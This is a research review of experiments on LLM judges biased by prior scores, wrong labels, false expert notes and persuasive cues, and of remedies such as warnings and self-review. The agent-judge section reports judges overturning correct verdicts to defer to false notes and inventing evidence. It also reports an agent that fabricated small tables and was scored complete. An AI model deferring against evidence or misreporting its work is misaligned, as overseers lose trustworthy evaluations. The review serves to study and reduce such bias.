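A score of 4.043 is closer than 3.817 to the 4.245 that the ordinary prompt gives without metadata. That might be good enough for a developer who cares about the final score, if every summary in the pipeline is a revision, although lowering the pass mark would achieve the same thing more openly. In a pipeline that also scores first attempts, a rewritten summary would still score about 0.46 points below an identical summary that had never failed. The experiment has no human score for this summary, so nobody knows whether 4.245 or 4.500 is the better score.

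Without the warning, the judge's score rose by 0.267 for each point in the prior score. Step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled that slope, to 0.506. With the warning, the slope was −0.007, practically flat, but the judge still scored the summary lower whenever the metadata was present. A developer who checked only whether prior scores of 1 and 3 led to different verdicts would have missed this remaining drop. This part of the experiment has no condition with only the revision notice, so it is unclear whether the drop came from the notice, the attempt number or the presence of a failing score.

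### Wrong labels on compliance messages

A second experiment is closer to summary labelling in that the judge picks a category, which is then checked against a human label. Reviewers had labelled 441 marketing campaign messages as "compliant", "drifting" or "shaft", the company's term for prohibited content. An older classifier based on Llama 3 8B had matched those labels on 219 messages and differed from them on 222.

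The researchers first took the 219 messages that the old classifier had got right. They gave each message one of the two wrong labels at random and had GPT-4.1 classify it with and without that label in the metadata, again at temperature 0.

| Prompt | Correct, no label | Correct, wrong label shown | Change (points) | 95% interval | Correct verdicts that became the suggested error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
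| Ordinary | 76.26% | 68.49% | −7.76 | −12.33 to −3.20 | 17 of 167 (10.18%) |
| With warning | 74.43% | 74.43% | 0.00 | −5.02 to 4.58 | 7 of 163 (4.29%) |
| Step by step | 68.04% | 62.56% | −5.48 | −10.50 to −0.46 | 20 of 149 (13.42%) |

Here the warning cut the loss of accuracy from 7.76 points to zero, an improvement with a 95% interval of 1.83 to 13.70 points. The share of correct verdicts that changed to the suggested error fell from 10.18% (interval 5.88 to 15.06%) to 4.29% (1.31 to 7.64%). Step-by-step reasoning made no clear difference to the bias. When no label was shown, it reduced accuracy by more than the wrong label had with the ordinary prompt.

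These data also show the cause of the errors more clearly than the score experiment did. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 made 52 errors without a label and 69 with one. The published percentages imply that verdicts matching the suggested wrong label rose from 25 to 41, while verdicts for the other wrong label rose only from 27 to 28. An attempt number or a revision notice could lower a judge's general opinion of a message, but neither could steer it towards the particular wrong category that the researchers had picked at random. Nearly all the extra errors must therefore come from the label.

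The zero in the second row is the net change in accuracy. Seven correct verdicts still changed to the suggested error, so at least seven wrong verdicts must have become correct for the total to stay at 163. Some of these 14 or more changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers did not subtract. The interval is also consistent with a loss of up to 5 points.

None of the 219 messages was compliant, so the test has no equivalent of a faithful summary recorded as "unfaithful". When most summaries are faithful, that is the case that distorts a reported error rate most.

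### Correcting an earlier mistake

For the 222 messages that the old classifier had got wrong, the metadata contained the classifier's real mistake. A second judge is supposed to catch such errors, but the full metadata roughly halved the share that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 21.62% without metadata to 11.26%. With only a revision notice, it corrected 22.97%. It made the same mistake as the classifier 65.77% of the time without seeing the old label and 81.53% of the time when the label was in the prompt.

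With the warning, the correction rate was 29.73% without metadata and 22.52% with it, a drop of 7.2 points instead of 10.4. The warning reduced the drop by less than it had on the other group of messages. The step-by-step prompt corrected 36.94% without metadata and 22.52% with it, a drop of 14.4 points. The two remedies therefore look equally good if only the runs with metadata are compared. Kapetanovic and colleagues give no intervals for these differences.

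The way the researchers divided the messages affects how to read the warning's cost. On the first group, the warning lowered uncued accuracy from 76.26% to 74.43%, a loss of four messages. On the second group it raised uncued accuracy by 18 messages. The groups consist of messages that the old classifier got right and messages that it got wrong, so anything that makes GPT-4.1 disagree with that classifier more often will look harmful in one group and helpful in the other. Putting the groups back together gives a fairer picture:

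| Prompt | Correct, no metadata | Correct, wrong label shown | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 215 of 441 (49%) | 175 (40%) | 40 |
| With warning | 229 (52%) | 213 (48%) | 16 |
| Step by step | 231 (52%) | 187 (42%) | 44 |

On all 441 messages, then, the warning removed a bit more than half of the damage and did not lower uncued accuracy.

However, every label shown in these tests was wrong. In real use the old classifier was right about half the time, and a judge that followed its correct labels would be more accurate. An effective warning would remove that benefit too. That loss is acceptable for a faithfulness label, since the verdict is supposed to depend on the source alone, but a company that only wants the most accurate final labels might decide otherwise.

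### Other attempts to make models ignore a number

The failed warning on the relativity summary fits earlier research on anchoring, most of which asked models to estimate quantities. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o forecasting questions with a prediction attributed to an expert, then told the models to ignore it. The instruction brought no significant improvement on 12 such questions. One question asked for the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa, with an expert prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 degrees apart without the instruction and 15.6 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step or to reflect on its answer did not help either. Lou and Sun also describe an earlier study by Nguyen, with only five financial questions, in which telling models to ignore the previous conversation did not reliably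 reduce anchoring.

Seeing both predictions at once did help GPT-4. When they lay on opposite sides of the answer it would have given without them, it gave almost exactly that answer. However, it may only have taken the midpoint of the two predictions, which would not be possible if one earlier reviewer had answered "faithful" and another "unfaithful".

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tried a vaguer instruction, to think "carefully and cautiously" before answering. The share of questions on which a number clearly shifted the answers rose from 35% to 37% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40% to 43% for Qwen2.5 7B. With a more structured prompt, in which the model first set itself a standard for rethinking the question, the share was 25% for Llama and 41% for Qwen. Together with the step-by-step results from GPT-4.1, these results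 suggest that extra reasoning is an unreliable remedy and needs testing on each judge model.

These results may apply only partly to judging, because a model asked about next Sunday's weather has little to go on besides the expert's figure, while a model judging a summary also has the source text.

### Why might the warning help with labels but not with scores?

Kapetanovic and colleagues do not settle why this happened, and the explanations below are conjecture. The most mundane is that the score test used only one summary, and another might have given the opposite result.

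The warning may have done much the same thing in both tests. On the summary, it stopped the judge from following the number, but the judge still marked down anything that followed a failed attempt. That tendency would lower a score, but it wouldn't favour "drifting" over "shaft". Once the judge stopped following the label, there may have been little bias left to affect a choice among three categories. If this is right, the result is less encouraging for summaries than it looks, because a vague sense that something failed before would favour "unfaithful" over "faithful". The partial recovery on the old classifier's mistakes also suggests that the warning never fully neutralised the label.

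Alternatively, the bias may have persisted in the labelling test but been too weak to change many verdicts. A small shift in judgement can lower a score without changing a label, as the average scores for the relativity summary show. With the ordinary prompt, adding the prior score lowered the average from 4.245, a pass, to 3.817, a fail. With the warning, the average fell from 4.500 to 4.043, which was still a pass. Someone who recorded only passes and fails might conclude that the warning had removed the bias, even though the average fell by about as much as it did without the warning.

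A model's confidence may also affect whether it follows an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models resisted an anchor when they were confident in their own answer, even if it was wrong, and followed the anchor when they were unsure, even if their own answer had been right. A judge may be more confident that a message advertises something prohibited than that a decent summary deserves a 4.2 rather than a 3.8. If so, a warning would work best on clear cases, where it is least necessary, and would do little for the claim about March.

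A different experiment suggests that the wording of the warning could be another part of the answer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, along with a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries in this record, so some replaced standards appeared as "in force". The table shows how many of 24 such outdated citations each judge caught.

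| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The warning truthfully stated that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. It restored nearly all the lost catches for three of the four judges, although Claude's recovery was too small to be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Shah and colleagues compare this with the failed warning on prior scores and note two differences that might matter. Their warning gave a specific reason to distrust the cue, which a bare order to disregard it does not, and the prompt contained evidence contradicting the cue. For a rewritten summary, the equivalent would be "The score above is for an earlier draft, which had a different text." Nobody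 has tested that sentence on summaries, but it is true and easy to try.

The warning also removed a benefit of the record. Some answers cited older standards that were still valid. From the documents alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly judged that 8 of 48 such standards had been replaced, and Gemini made the same mistake on 6. With the record, which was correct about these standards, neither model made this mistake, but adding the warning brought the errors back to 8 and 6. The judges seem to have ignored the record entirely instead of weighing it against the documents. Ignoring it would be the right response if it were a prior score on a discarded draft.

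### Scores given earlier in the same answer

A judge's earlier scores can also anchor its later ones. Developers often ask for several scores in one answer to save money, so each score becomes part of the text that precedes the next. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found this effect on real source-summary pairs from SummEval. GPT-4 scored each summary for coherence and then for consistency, which in that dataset means agreement with the source. The correlation between its two scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

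A correlation of 0.979 means that the consistency score added almost no information to the coherence score, though some correlation is natural because well-ordered summaries may also tend to be accurate. The library summary with the wrong cost reads smoothly, and a judge that had just scored it high for coherence would probably score it high for accuracy too.

Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence to different places in the list. GPT-3.5's coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' scores when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came fourth. The decline is modest, and both models are now very old. But a warning about metadata doesn't address this anchor, because the judge writes the earlier scores itself after reading the prompt. Asking for the faithfulness label in a separate call removes the anchor, and if that costs too much, the label can at least come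 first.

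## An expert's note shown to a judge that can check the evidence

An earlier score usually refers to an earlier draft, but a reviewer's note gives an opinion of the text the judge is about to assess. Brown and colleagues gave false notes like this to judges that could check them. The judges assess the work of AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks step by step. Each judge receives a record of the agent's steps and has tools for checking whether the agent completed the task, such as code execution, database queries and web search.

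A judge that can check the evidence ought to be hard to mislead. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that bases its verdict on explicit checks and their results. These checks help when the prompt contains nothing misleading. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that tools raised judges' F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.13, to 0.72.

### A note that contradicts the judge

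Brown and colleagues put the note in the system prompt (the standing instructions) and made it contradict the judge's majority verdict from three runs without the note. If the judge had passed the work, they wrote that a domain expert had reviewed it and "determined with confidence that the agent left some of the task's requirements UNMET". If the judge had failed the work, they wrote that the expert had found that the agent met all the requirements.

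Each dataset came with automatic checks that determined whether the agent had really succeeded. The note always contradicted the uncued verdict, and only two verdicts were possible, so the note was false when the uncued verdict was right and true when that verdict was wrong. A harmful flip therefore means the judge accepted a false note, and a helpful flip means it accepted a true one.

The roughly 980 tasks came from five datasets. Three are parts of *AJ-Bench* and cover databases, file organisation and web research. The others are SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they work from a command line. SWE-Bench-Verified supplied about half of the tasks.

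| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Range across datasets | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36–48% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6–48% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12–77% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3–27% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Brown and colleagues report a headline figure of up to 40%, which is Opus's average with all datasets weighted equally. The highest single rate is 77%, for Qwen on the database tasks, but it is based on only 47 correct verdicts.

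Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges that assess whether two database entries refer to the same thing. Opus 4.7 agreed best with human scores when the prompt hid the alignment system's decision, but was also the most sensitive to that decision when the prompt showed it. A developer who picks a judge by its accuracy on clean prompts could therefore end up with one that is easily swayed.

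Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed because its 81 helpful flips offset its 78 harmful ones. Its low rate of harmful flips may partly reflect a bias toward its own work, since Sonnet was also the agent in SWE-Bench-Verified and Terminal-Bench. But Sonnet was still less affected than Opus on the three *AJ-Bench* datasets, where other models had done the work. The note overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts there and 40% of Opus's.

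The cued verdict is also a majority of three runs, which reduces random variation but does not remove it. If a judge gives the right verdict in 80% of single runs on a task, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time, so a fresh set of three would reverse a correct majority about 10% of the time. A second uncued set would have measured this variation. Random variation is unlikely to explain much of Opus's 38%, but it matters for the smallest rates, including those that remain after a remedy.

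### Which features of the note matter

To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet a more sensitive task. It received failed attempts and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained. They then added a note naming all of these kinds and measured

effect = (errors marked with note − errors marked without) / (all kinds − errors marked without).

If Sonnet marked two of nine kinds without the note and six with it, the effect would be 4/7, or 57%. A score of 100% means the note led it to mark everything.

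| Feature | Effect of each version |
|---|---|
| Assertion or request | The errors are present: 46–65%. The expert flagged them, please verify: 22–24% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Earlier model judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appearing to": 35%. "Possibly": 22% |
| Position | System prompt: 77%. Message after the agent's record: 66%. Within the record: 34–43% |

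Asking the judge to verify the errors had less than half the effect of asserting them, even though the request still said an expert had flagged them. A developer who wants to keep a reviewer's note could write, "The reviewer questioned the opening date; check it against the source." Removing the reviewer's name would help much less, because an unattributed assertion still had an effect of 62%. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length.

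The experiment had no answer key for the kinds of error, so some of the extra marks may have been correct. It shows which wordings influence Sonnet most, but not how many mistakes each one causes.

In a separate test, with all four judges and the original pass-or-fail question, Brown and colleagues tried a deliberately weak note. Its writer said they had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent "might not have fully completed the task". The note overturned 11% of correct verdicts when every judge and dataset counted equally, and 8% when every verdict counted equally. The confident expert's note overturned 31% and 26% on the same two measures. Some of the weak note's 8 to 11% may be ordinary variation between runs, so its actual effect could be noticeably smaller.

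### Notes that condemn and notes that approve

On four of the five datasets, a false note that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false note that it had succeeded. The rates were 61% and 34% on database tasks, 50% and 18% on file tasks, 53% and 14% on web research, and 28% and 5% on command-line tasks. SWE-Bench-Verified showed the opposite pattern, with 21% for false notes of failure and 36% for false notes of success. Brown and colleagues suspect that the passing tests in its records make it harder to persuade the judge that good work failed.

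Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false assurances did more harm than false alarms when models audited computer code for security flaws. They gave the models notes from an analysis program about individual operations in the code, and some of the notes were false. A false assurance that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. A false alarm that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

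The difference may come from how specific the notes were. A judge can refute "this check is missing" by finding the check, but to refute "some requirements are unmet" it has to go through every requirement, and even then it may not rule out that the expert saw something it missed. If this explanation is right, a judge would be more likely to mark down a faithful summary after reading "this summary contains an unsupported claim" than after reading "the source never mentions the library's reopening", which one sentence of the article disproves. No experiment has compared the two kinds of note directly.

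### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three kinds, each of which they illustrate with paired runs:

- **Over-trust.** The judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it. In one database task, the judge confirmed with and without the note that the agent had added all 200 customer records. Without the note it passed the work. With the note it wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed it.
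- **Hallucination.** The judge invents evidence or a requirement. An agent had sorted nine files by size into the correct folders, as the judge confirmed. The judge then failed the work on the theory that an official checker would look in another directory, although its own check had shown that this was the directory under evaluation.
- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. An agent that was supposed to analyse about 300,000 employee records had instead made up tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When the note described the work as complete, it made 11 calls, never opened the real tables and gave a score of 95.

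Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. The two open models had a more even mix. These shares come from a sample of 197 tasks and include both graded and pass-or-fail judgements.

Three models (Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick) did the sorting by majority vote, with Opus breaking ties. Each model received the judge's runs with and without the note, and the correct outcome. To check the models' sorting, three people independently sorted 97 harmful flips in pass-or-fail verdicts. All three people agreed on 76% of these, and their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination.

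The panel of models matched the human majority on 74% of the flips. It labelled 26 flips as hallucinations, compared with nine for the human majority, mostly because it labelled over-trust as hallucination. Opus alone did slightly better than the panel, while DeepSeek-R1 matched the human majority 34% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three labels. The exact share of each type of failure is therefore uncertain, but the human check supports the finding that over-trust was the most common.

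Over-trust covers two behaviours that call for different remedies. The database judge openly deferred to the expert. In another example, the judge read the same answer differently once it was shown the note. The task required a link to a film's cast page, and the agent's answer named the page in a footnote without giving its address. The judge passed the answer without the note, on the grounds that the footnote "implies the URL", but failed it with the note because it "merely describes the page without linking it". Each reading appeared in all three runs of its condition.

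The second example is confirmation bias in the sense used here, because the judge had the same evidence and applied a stricter standard to it. A judge could easily do the same to "opens in March" in the library summary. Brown and colleagues don't report how much of the over-trust was open deference and how much was stricter reading, so a developer can't tell from the 67 to 75% how often a judge knowingly sets aside its own conclusion.

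The Claude judges' harmful flips were more common in runs with more steps, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet, while the correlations for the open models were negative. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a Claude judge to investigate more would not fix the problem, but the correlations can't establish this, because hard or ambiguous tasks probably take more steps and also leave more room for a note to influence the verdict.

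### Four remedies

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies, all on Sonnet:

- The guard instruction is one line in the system prompt. It warns that any earlier review or stated outcome "may be unreliable or adversarial" and tells the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence.
- The evidence checklist makes the judge work out the task's requirements, cite something it has observed for each one, and pass the work only if it can do so for all of them.
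- The learned skill is a page of advice distilled from the judge's past runs. It covers checking claims, listing requirements and ignoring earlier verdicts.
- The sufficiency gate is a second pass without tools, which overturns a "fail" verdict that does not cite a specific observed failure.

The last column of the table follows from the flip rates and is explained below.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Raises accuracy if uncued accuracy is above |
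|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | – |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 58% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 85% |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 63% |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | 33% |

The simplest remedy, an instruction, reduced harmful flips the most. But Brown and colleagues knew when they wrote it that the note would cite an authority, which gave it an advantage. The learned skill had the same advantage, since it specifically mentions claims that an expert has already reviewed the work. Brown and colleagues call both results an optimistic bound. A developer who doesn't know what cues a prompt will contain may write a less suitable warning.

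The instruction did not need to name the expert or say that this particular note was false. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a similarly general instruction to disregard metadata, which failed on GPT-4.1's summary scores. But Brown and colleagues measured changed verdicts rather than average scores, so they could have missed a small remaining shift.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) also found that a warning had a partial effect. The study gave two open models a suggested answer in what looked like a retrieved web page, attributed either to a professor or to the writer's dog. Warning the models not to rely on the answer made both follow it less, whichever source was named, but did not stop them completely.

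Requiring evidence barely reduced harmful flips, whereas the evidence-first prompt kept verdicts steady under authorship labels. One likely reason is that the Claude judges usually had the right evidence already. The judge in the footnote example could cite the footnote accurately and still decide it failed the requirement. The sufficiency gate has the same weakness, since a missing web address counts as a specific observed failure. The gate also cannot catch work that a false note has led the judge to pass.

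### When the instruction raises accuracy

The guard instruction lowered the rate of harmful flips by 13 percentage points and the rate of helpful flips by 18, so Brown and colleagues say it reduced the benefit more than the harm. In relative terms, however, harmful flips fell by 72% and helpful flips by 60%, so the remaining flips were more likely to be helpful than before. Whether the instruction raises accuracy depends on how often the judge was initially right.

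Let *p* be the judge's uncued accuracy on the items where the note contradicts it. Assume that the instruction does not change uncued verdicts, which Brown and colleagues do not test. Then

accuracy without the instruction = 0.82*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*),

accuracy with the instruction = 0.95*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*).

The first term in each line counts correct verdicts that survive the note, and the second counts wrong verdicts that the note corrects. The instruction raises accuracy when

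0.13*p* > 0.18(1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above about 58%. The same calculation gives the other thresholds in the last column of the table. Deleting the note is a further option, and its accuracy is simply *p*.

| Uncued accuracy where the note disagrees (*p*) | Note, no instruction | Note and instruction | Note deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| 75% | 69% | 74% | 75% |
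| 90% | 77% | 87% | 90% |

In the experiment the note contradicted every verdict, so *p* was the judge's overall accuracy, which was 74.7% for Sonnet. At that level the instruction recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to the note, and deleting the note does slightly better. Deletion is always the best option when *p* is above about 71%. The evidence checklist would lower accuracy by about a point.

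A real reviewer may be right much more often than this note was. If a judge and a reviewer each label 90% of summaries correctly and make independent mistakes, they disagree on 18% of summaries. Each is right on half of those, so *p* is 50% and the instruction would reduce accuracy on the disputed summaries. If the reviewer were right only 70% of the time, *p* would be 79% and the instruction would help. A developer therefore needs to check a sample of the disputed summaries by hand to estimate how often the judge is right on them.

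The 58% threshold is approximate. The remedies experiment has baselines of 18% and 30%, but the counts in the main experiment give 11% and 33% for the same judge, and Brown and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the instruction reduced the main experiment's rates in the same proportions, the threshold would be about 72%, just below Sonnet's accuracy, and the instruction would make almost no difference overall.

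Losing a helpful flip does not always mean losing good judgement, because the judge may simply have deferred to a note that happened to be right. Across the four judges, about 33% of helpful flips came from a new and decisive check, 38% from reinterpreting evidence the judge already had, and 29% from such deference. In one of the best cases, a website blocked the judge from a page it needed. Without a note, the judge assumed that the agent's claim about the page was true, but with a note it found an archived copy that disproved the claim. An ideal instruction would preserve this kind of correction and remove the deference. Brown and colleagues do not report which kind of flip their instruction removed.

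Other experiments suggest that deference to a user is hard to separate from willingness to follow a trustworthy source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an answer suggested by either the user or a source described as trustworthy. For half of the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, but it also followed the source only 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Prompts warning against deference to the user made the models follow both the user and the source less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models).

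Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained small open models to resist unsupported pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often after the training, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when given real evidence. Training is a much stronger intervention than one line in a prompt, but a developer who tests a guardrail only with false notes could not tell whether it also makes the judge correct fewer of its mistakes.

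### A judge with the source in front of it

A summary judge already has the document that settles the question, so it has less opportunity to stop searching too early, though it could still read only part of a long source. The other failures can occur without tools. Once the database judge had counted the 200 records, it faced much the same choice as a judge that has read "The council paid half" and must decide whether to trust the article or the reviewer. The verdicts are also structured similarly, since one unmet requirement fails a task just as one unsupported claim fails a summary.

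The percentages varied too much between datasets to predict the rate for summaries, and the reason for the variation is unclear. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges resist a note better when they can check the work directly, as with the software tests in SWE-Bench-Verified. Sonnet and Qwen fit this idea, since both had their lowest rates on that dataset. But Opus flipped 37% of its correct verdicts there, about the same share as elsewhere, and GPT-OSS flipped 36% there and only 6% in web research.

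Shah and colleagues' test of outdated internet standards offers a closer comparison, because its judges had both documents in the prompt along with the faulty record. With the record in the prompt, the four judges missed 77 outdated citations in total. In 75 of those cases the reply raised no objection, so it would not have alerted a developer to the conflict.

Presenting the record's line as an "unverified note from an automated tagger" restored most of the catches for three judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 1 to 18 of 24, GPT-5.5 from 9 to 24 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 9 to 17. Gemma 4 went only from 0 to 2. Lowering a note's apparent authority can therefore work even when the judge can see the documents, as it did with Sonnet's error marking. False alarms on valid standards also returned, as they did with the warning that the record was incomplete.

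Shah and colleagues also tried letting the judge report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used this option on 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but no other judge used it on more than three. For summaries, a developer could add a field where the judge reports whether the reviewer's note conflicts with the source, and send the reported conflicts to a person, though the results suggest that some judges would rarely report one.

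When a note makes a specific claim, checking the note separately is more promising. Liu and Gao's best prompt instruction presented the analysis program's assurances as claims to verify. It worked in their first experiment but failed on new data. They then had the model check each note against the code in a separate call and showed the auditor which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false and did not reduce it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

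For the library summary, the developer could send the reviewer's remark "the source does not say that the council paid half" to a separate call, along with the article. That call would find the sentence about the council, which would give the final judge evidence that the remark was wrong. This helps less when the reviewer has only written "unfaithful". To check that note, the separate call would have to judge the whole summary, and with that verdict the developer would no longer need to show the note to the judge.

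## Warning the judge about a named bias, or having it review its own verdict

Brown and colleagues tested an instruction not to defer, which, like Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning to disregard metadata, concerns a kind of information in the prompt. A developer can instead describe the bias itself before the judge decides, or have the judge decide first and then check its verdict for that bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues compared these two methods in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*.

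### Two methods and seven tests

The advance warning describes the bias and gives the judge instructions for avoiding it. The warning about majority opinion uses "90% of people prefer..." as an example of a claim to ignore, which is almost the wording of the cue in the test. The warning about authority states that citations don't make an answer correct and that an answer can sound casual or unsure and still be right.

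The multiple-choice prompt quoted earlier adds the warning to its request for impartiality. The printed prompts for comparing two answers replace that request with the warning, so those tests compare a general request for impartiality with a specific warning. The majority-opinion prompt also changes the criterion from factual correctness to how well an answer follows the instruction. The new criterion fits that test's labels better, because they record which answer a person preferred, and the change could account for some of the improvement.

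Self-review has three steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict with the ordinary prompt.
2. The same model receives the question, the answers, the verdict and a definition of the bias, and decides whether the verdict was biased. It may answer "yes" only if there is "clear, specific evidence".
3. The judge decides again, with the first verdict and the analysis in its prompt.

The last step shows the judge an earlier verdict, which is itself an expectation cue. To check whether Claude favored the verdict because it was its own, the researchers described it as another model's, and accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. But Claude saw the verdict either way, so this check can't show whether the verdict anchored its second decision.

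Each of the seven tests has 500 items:

| Bias | What the researchers did | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swapped the order of the answers | Chat responses |
| Length | Cut the right answer to a bare number and left the wrong one long | School mathematics |
| Majority opinion | Added a line that 90% of people believe the worse answer is better | Chat responses |
| Sentiment | Gave the right answer a negative tone and the wrong ones a positive tone | Science questions |
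| Authority | Added invented citations to the wrong answer and made the right one casual | Questions about common misconceptions |
| Confidence | Made the wrong answer certain and the right one hesitant | Questions about common misconceptions |
| Formatting | Gave the wrong answer a textbook layout and the right one plain text | School mathematics |

The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 26B. In every test, the judge picked an answer to a question and had no document to check it against. None of the tests used source-summary pairs.

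### Majority opinion and invented citations

The majority and authority tests come closest to giving the judge an expected answer. The figures show the share of verdicts that were correct when the cue was present.

| Cue | Judge | Ordinary prompt | Advance warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Claude Opus 4.6 | .954 | .968 | .974 |
| Majority opinion | GPT-OSS-120B | .884 | .890 | .928 |
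| Majority opinion | Gemma 4 26B | .902 | .958 | .962 |
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | .788 | .906 | .844 |
| Invented citations | GPT-OSS-120B | .712 | .828 | .824 |
| Invented citations | Gemma 4 26B | .510 | .748 | .656 |

In the authority test, the warning added between 58 and 119 correct verdicts out of 500. In the majority test, it added 28 for Gemma but only seven for Claude and three for GPT-OSS, and those two smaller gains could be due to chance. The paper reports results for Claude's type-specific self-review more than once, and the scores for the same test differ by up to 1.4 points, even though the researchers ran every model at temperature 0.

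The majority test comes from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, telling an older judge, Llama 3.1 70B, to avoid specific biases raised its accuracy on the test only from .656 to .664. Newer models may make better use of a warning, but the prompts were also worded differently.

Yin and colleagues report no run without the line, which makes the high scores under the ordinary prompt hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues' published figures imply that their eight judges picked the preferred answer about 66% of the time without the line and 55% with it. The newer judges reached 88 to 95% with the line pointing to the worse answer. They may be better judges, or may have seen some of this public data in training. But people often disagree about which chat response is better, so 95% is surprisingly high. Perhaps some judges took such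 an obvious attempt at persuasion as a sign that the other answer was better.

### Where the warning lowered performance

The warning raised the score in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and test, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one. All three judges lost 0.4 to 0.8 points in the formatting test. GPT-OSS and Gemma lost 0.6 and 1.0 points in the length test, and GPT-OSS lost 0.2 in the sentiment test. The largest drop was in the position test, where Claude gave the same verdict in both orders 85.6% of the time, down from 87.4%.

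These drops are small enough to be due to chance, but the gains aren't as consistent as the abstract suggests. Self-review was more consistent, improving scores in 20 of the 21 combinations. The exception was GPT-OSS's score in the position test, which fell from .800 to .782.

### Why self-review repaired fewer authority errors

With the ordinary prompt, Claude got 106 of the 500 authority items wrong. The advance warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-review corrected 28. The total scores imply that the warning also turned three correct verdicts into errors, while self-review introduced no new errors.

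The main reason is that Claude reviews whether its verdict was biased, not whether it was right. In one item, the question was what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer expressed doubt that vaccines cause autism, and the wrong one presented the paper as having documented a link. Claude chose the wrong answer. In its review, it noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, which was a reason to change the verdict, but it found no bias because the choice could have rested on relevance to the question.

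The high standard of proof makes this outcome more likely because the prompt requires the judge to classify ambiguous cases as unbiased. An advance warning avoids the problem because the judge only has to discount the citation, not determine why it reached its verdict.

When a judge reviews its verdict on a summary, the prompt could ask directly whether the source supports the claim. Suppose a judge has rejected the library summary after seeing a reviewer's note. Instead of asking "Did the note influence you?", which leads the judge to guess about its motives, the prompt could send it back to the evidence by asking "Which sentence in the article contradicts the summary?" This experiment did not test reviews that ask about the evidence.

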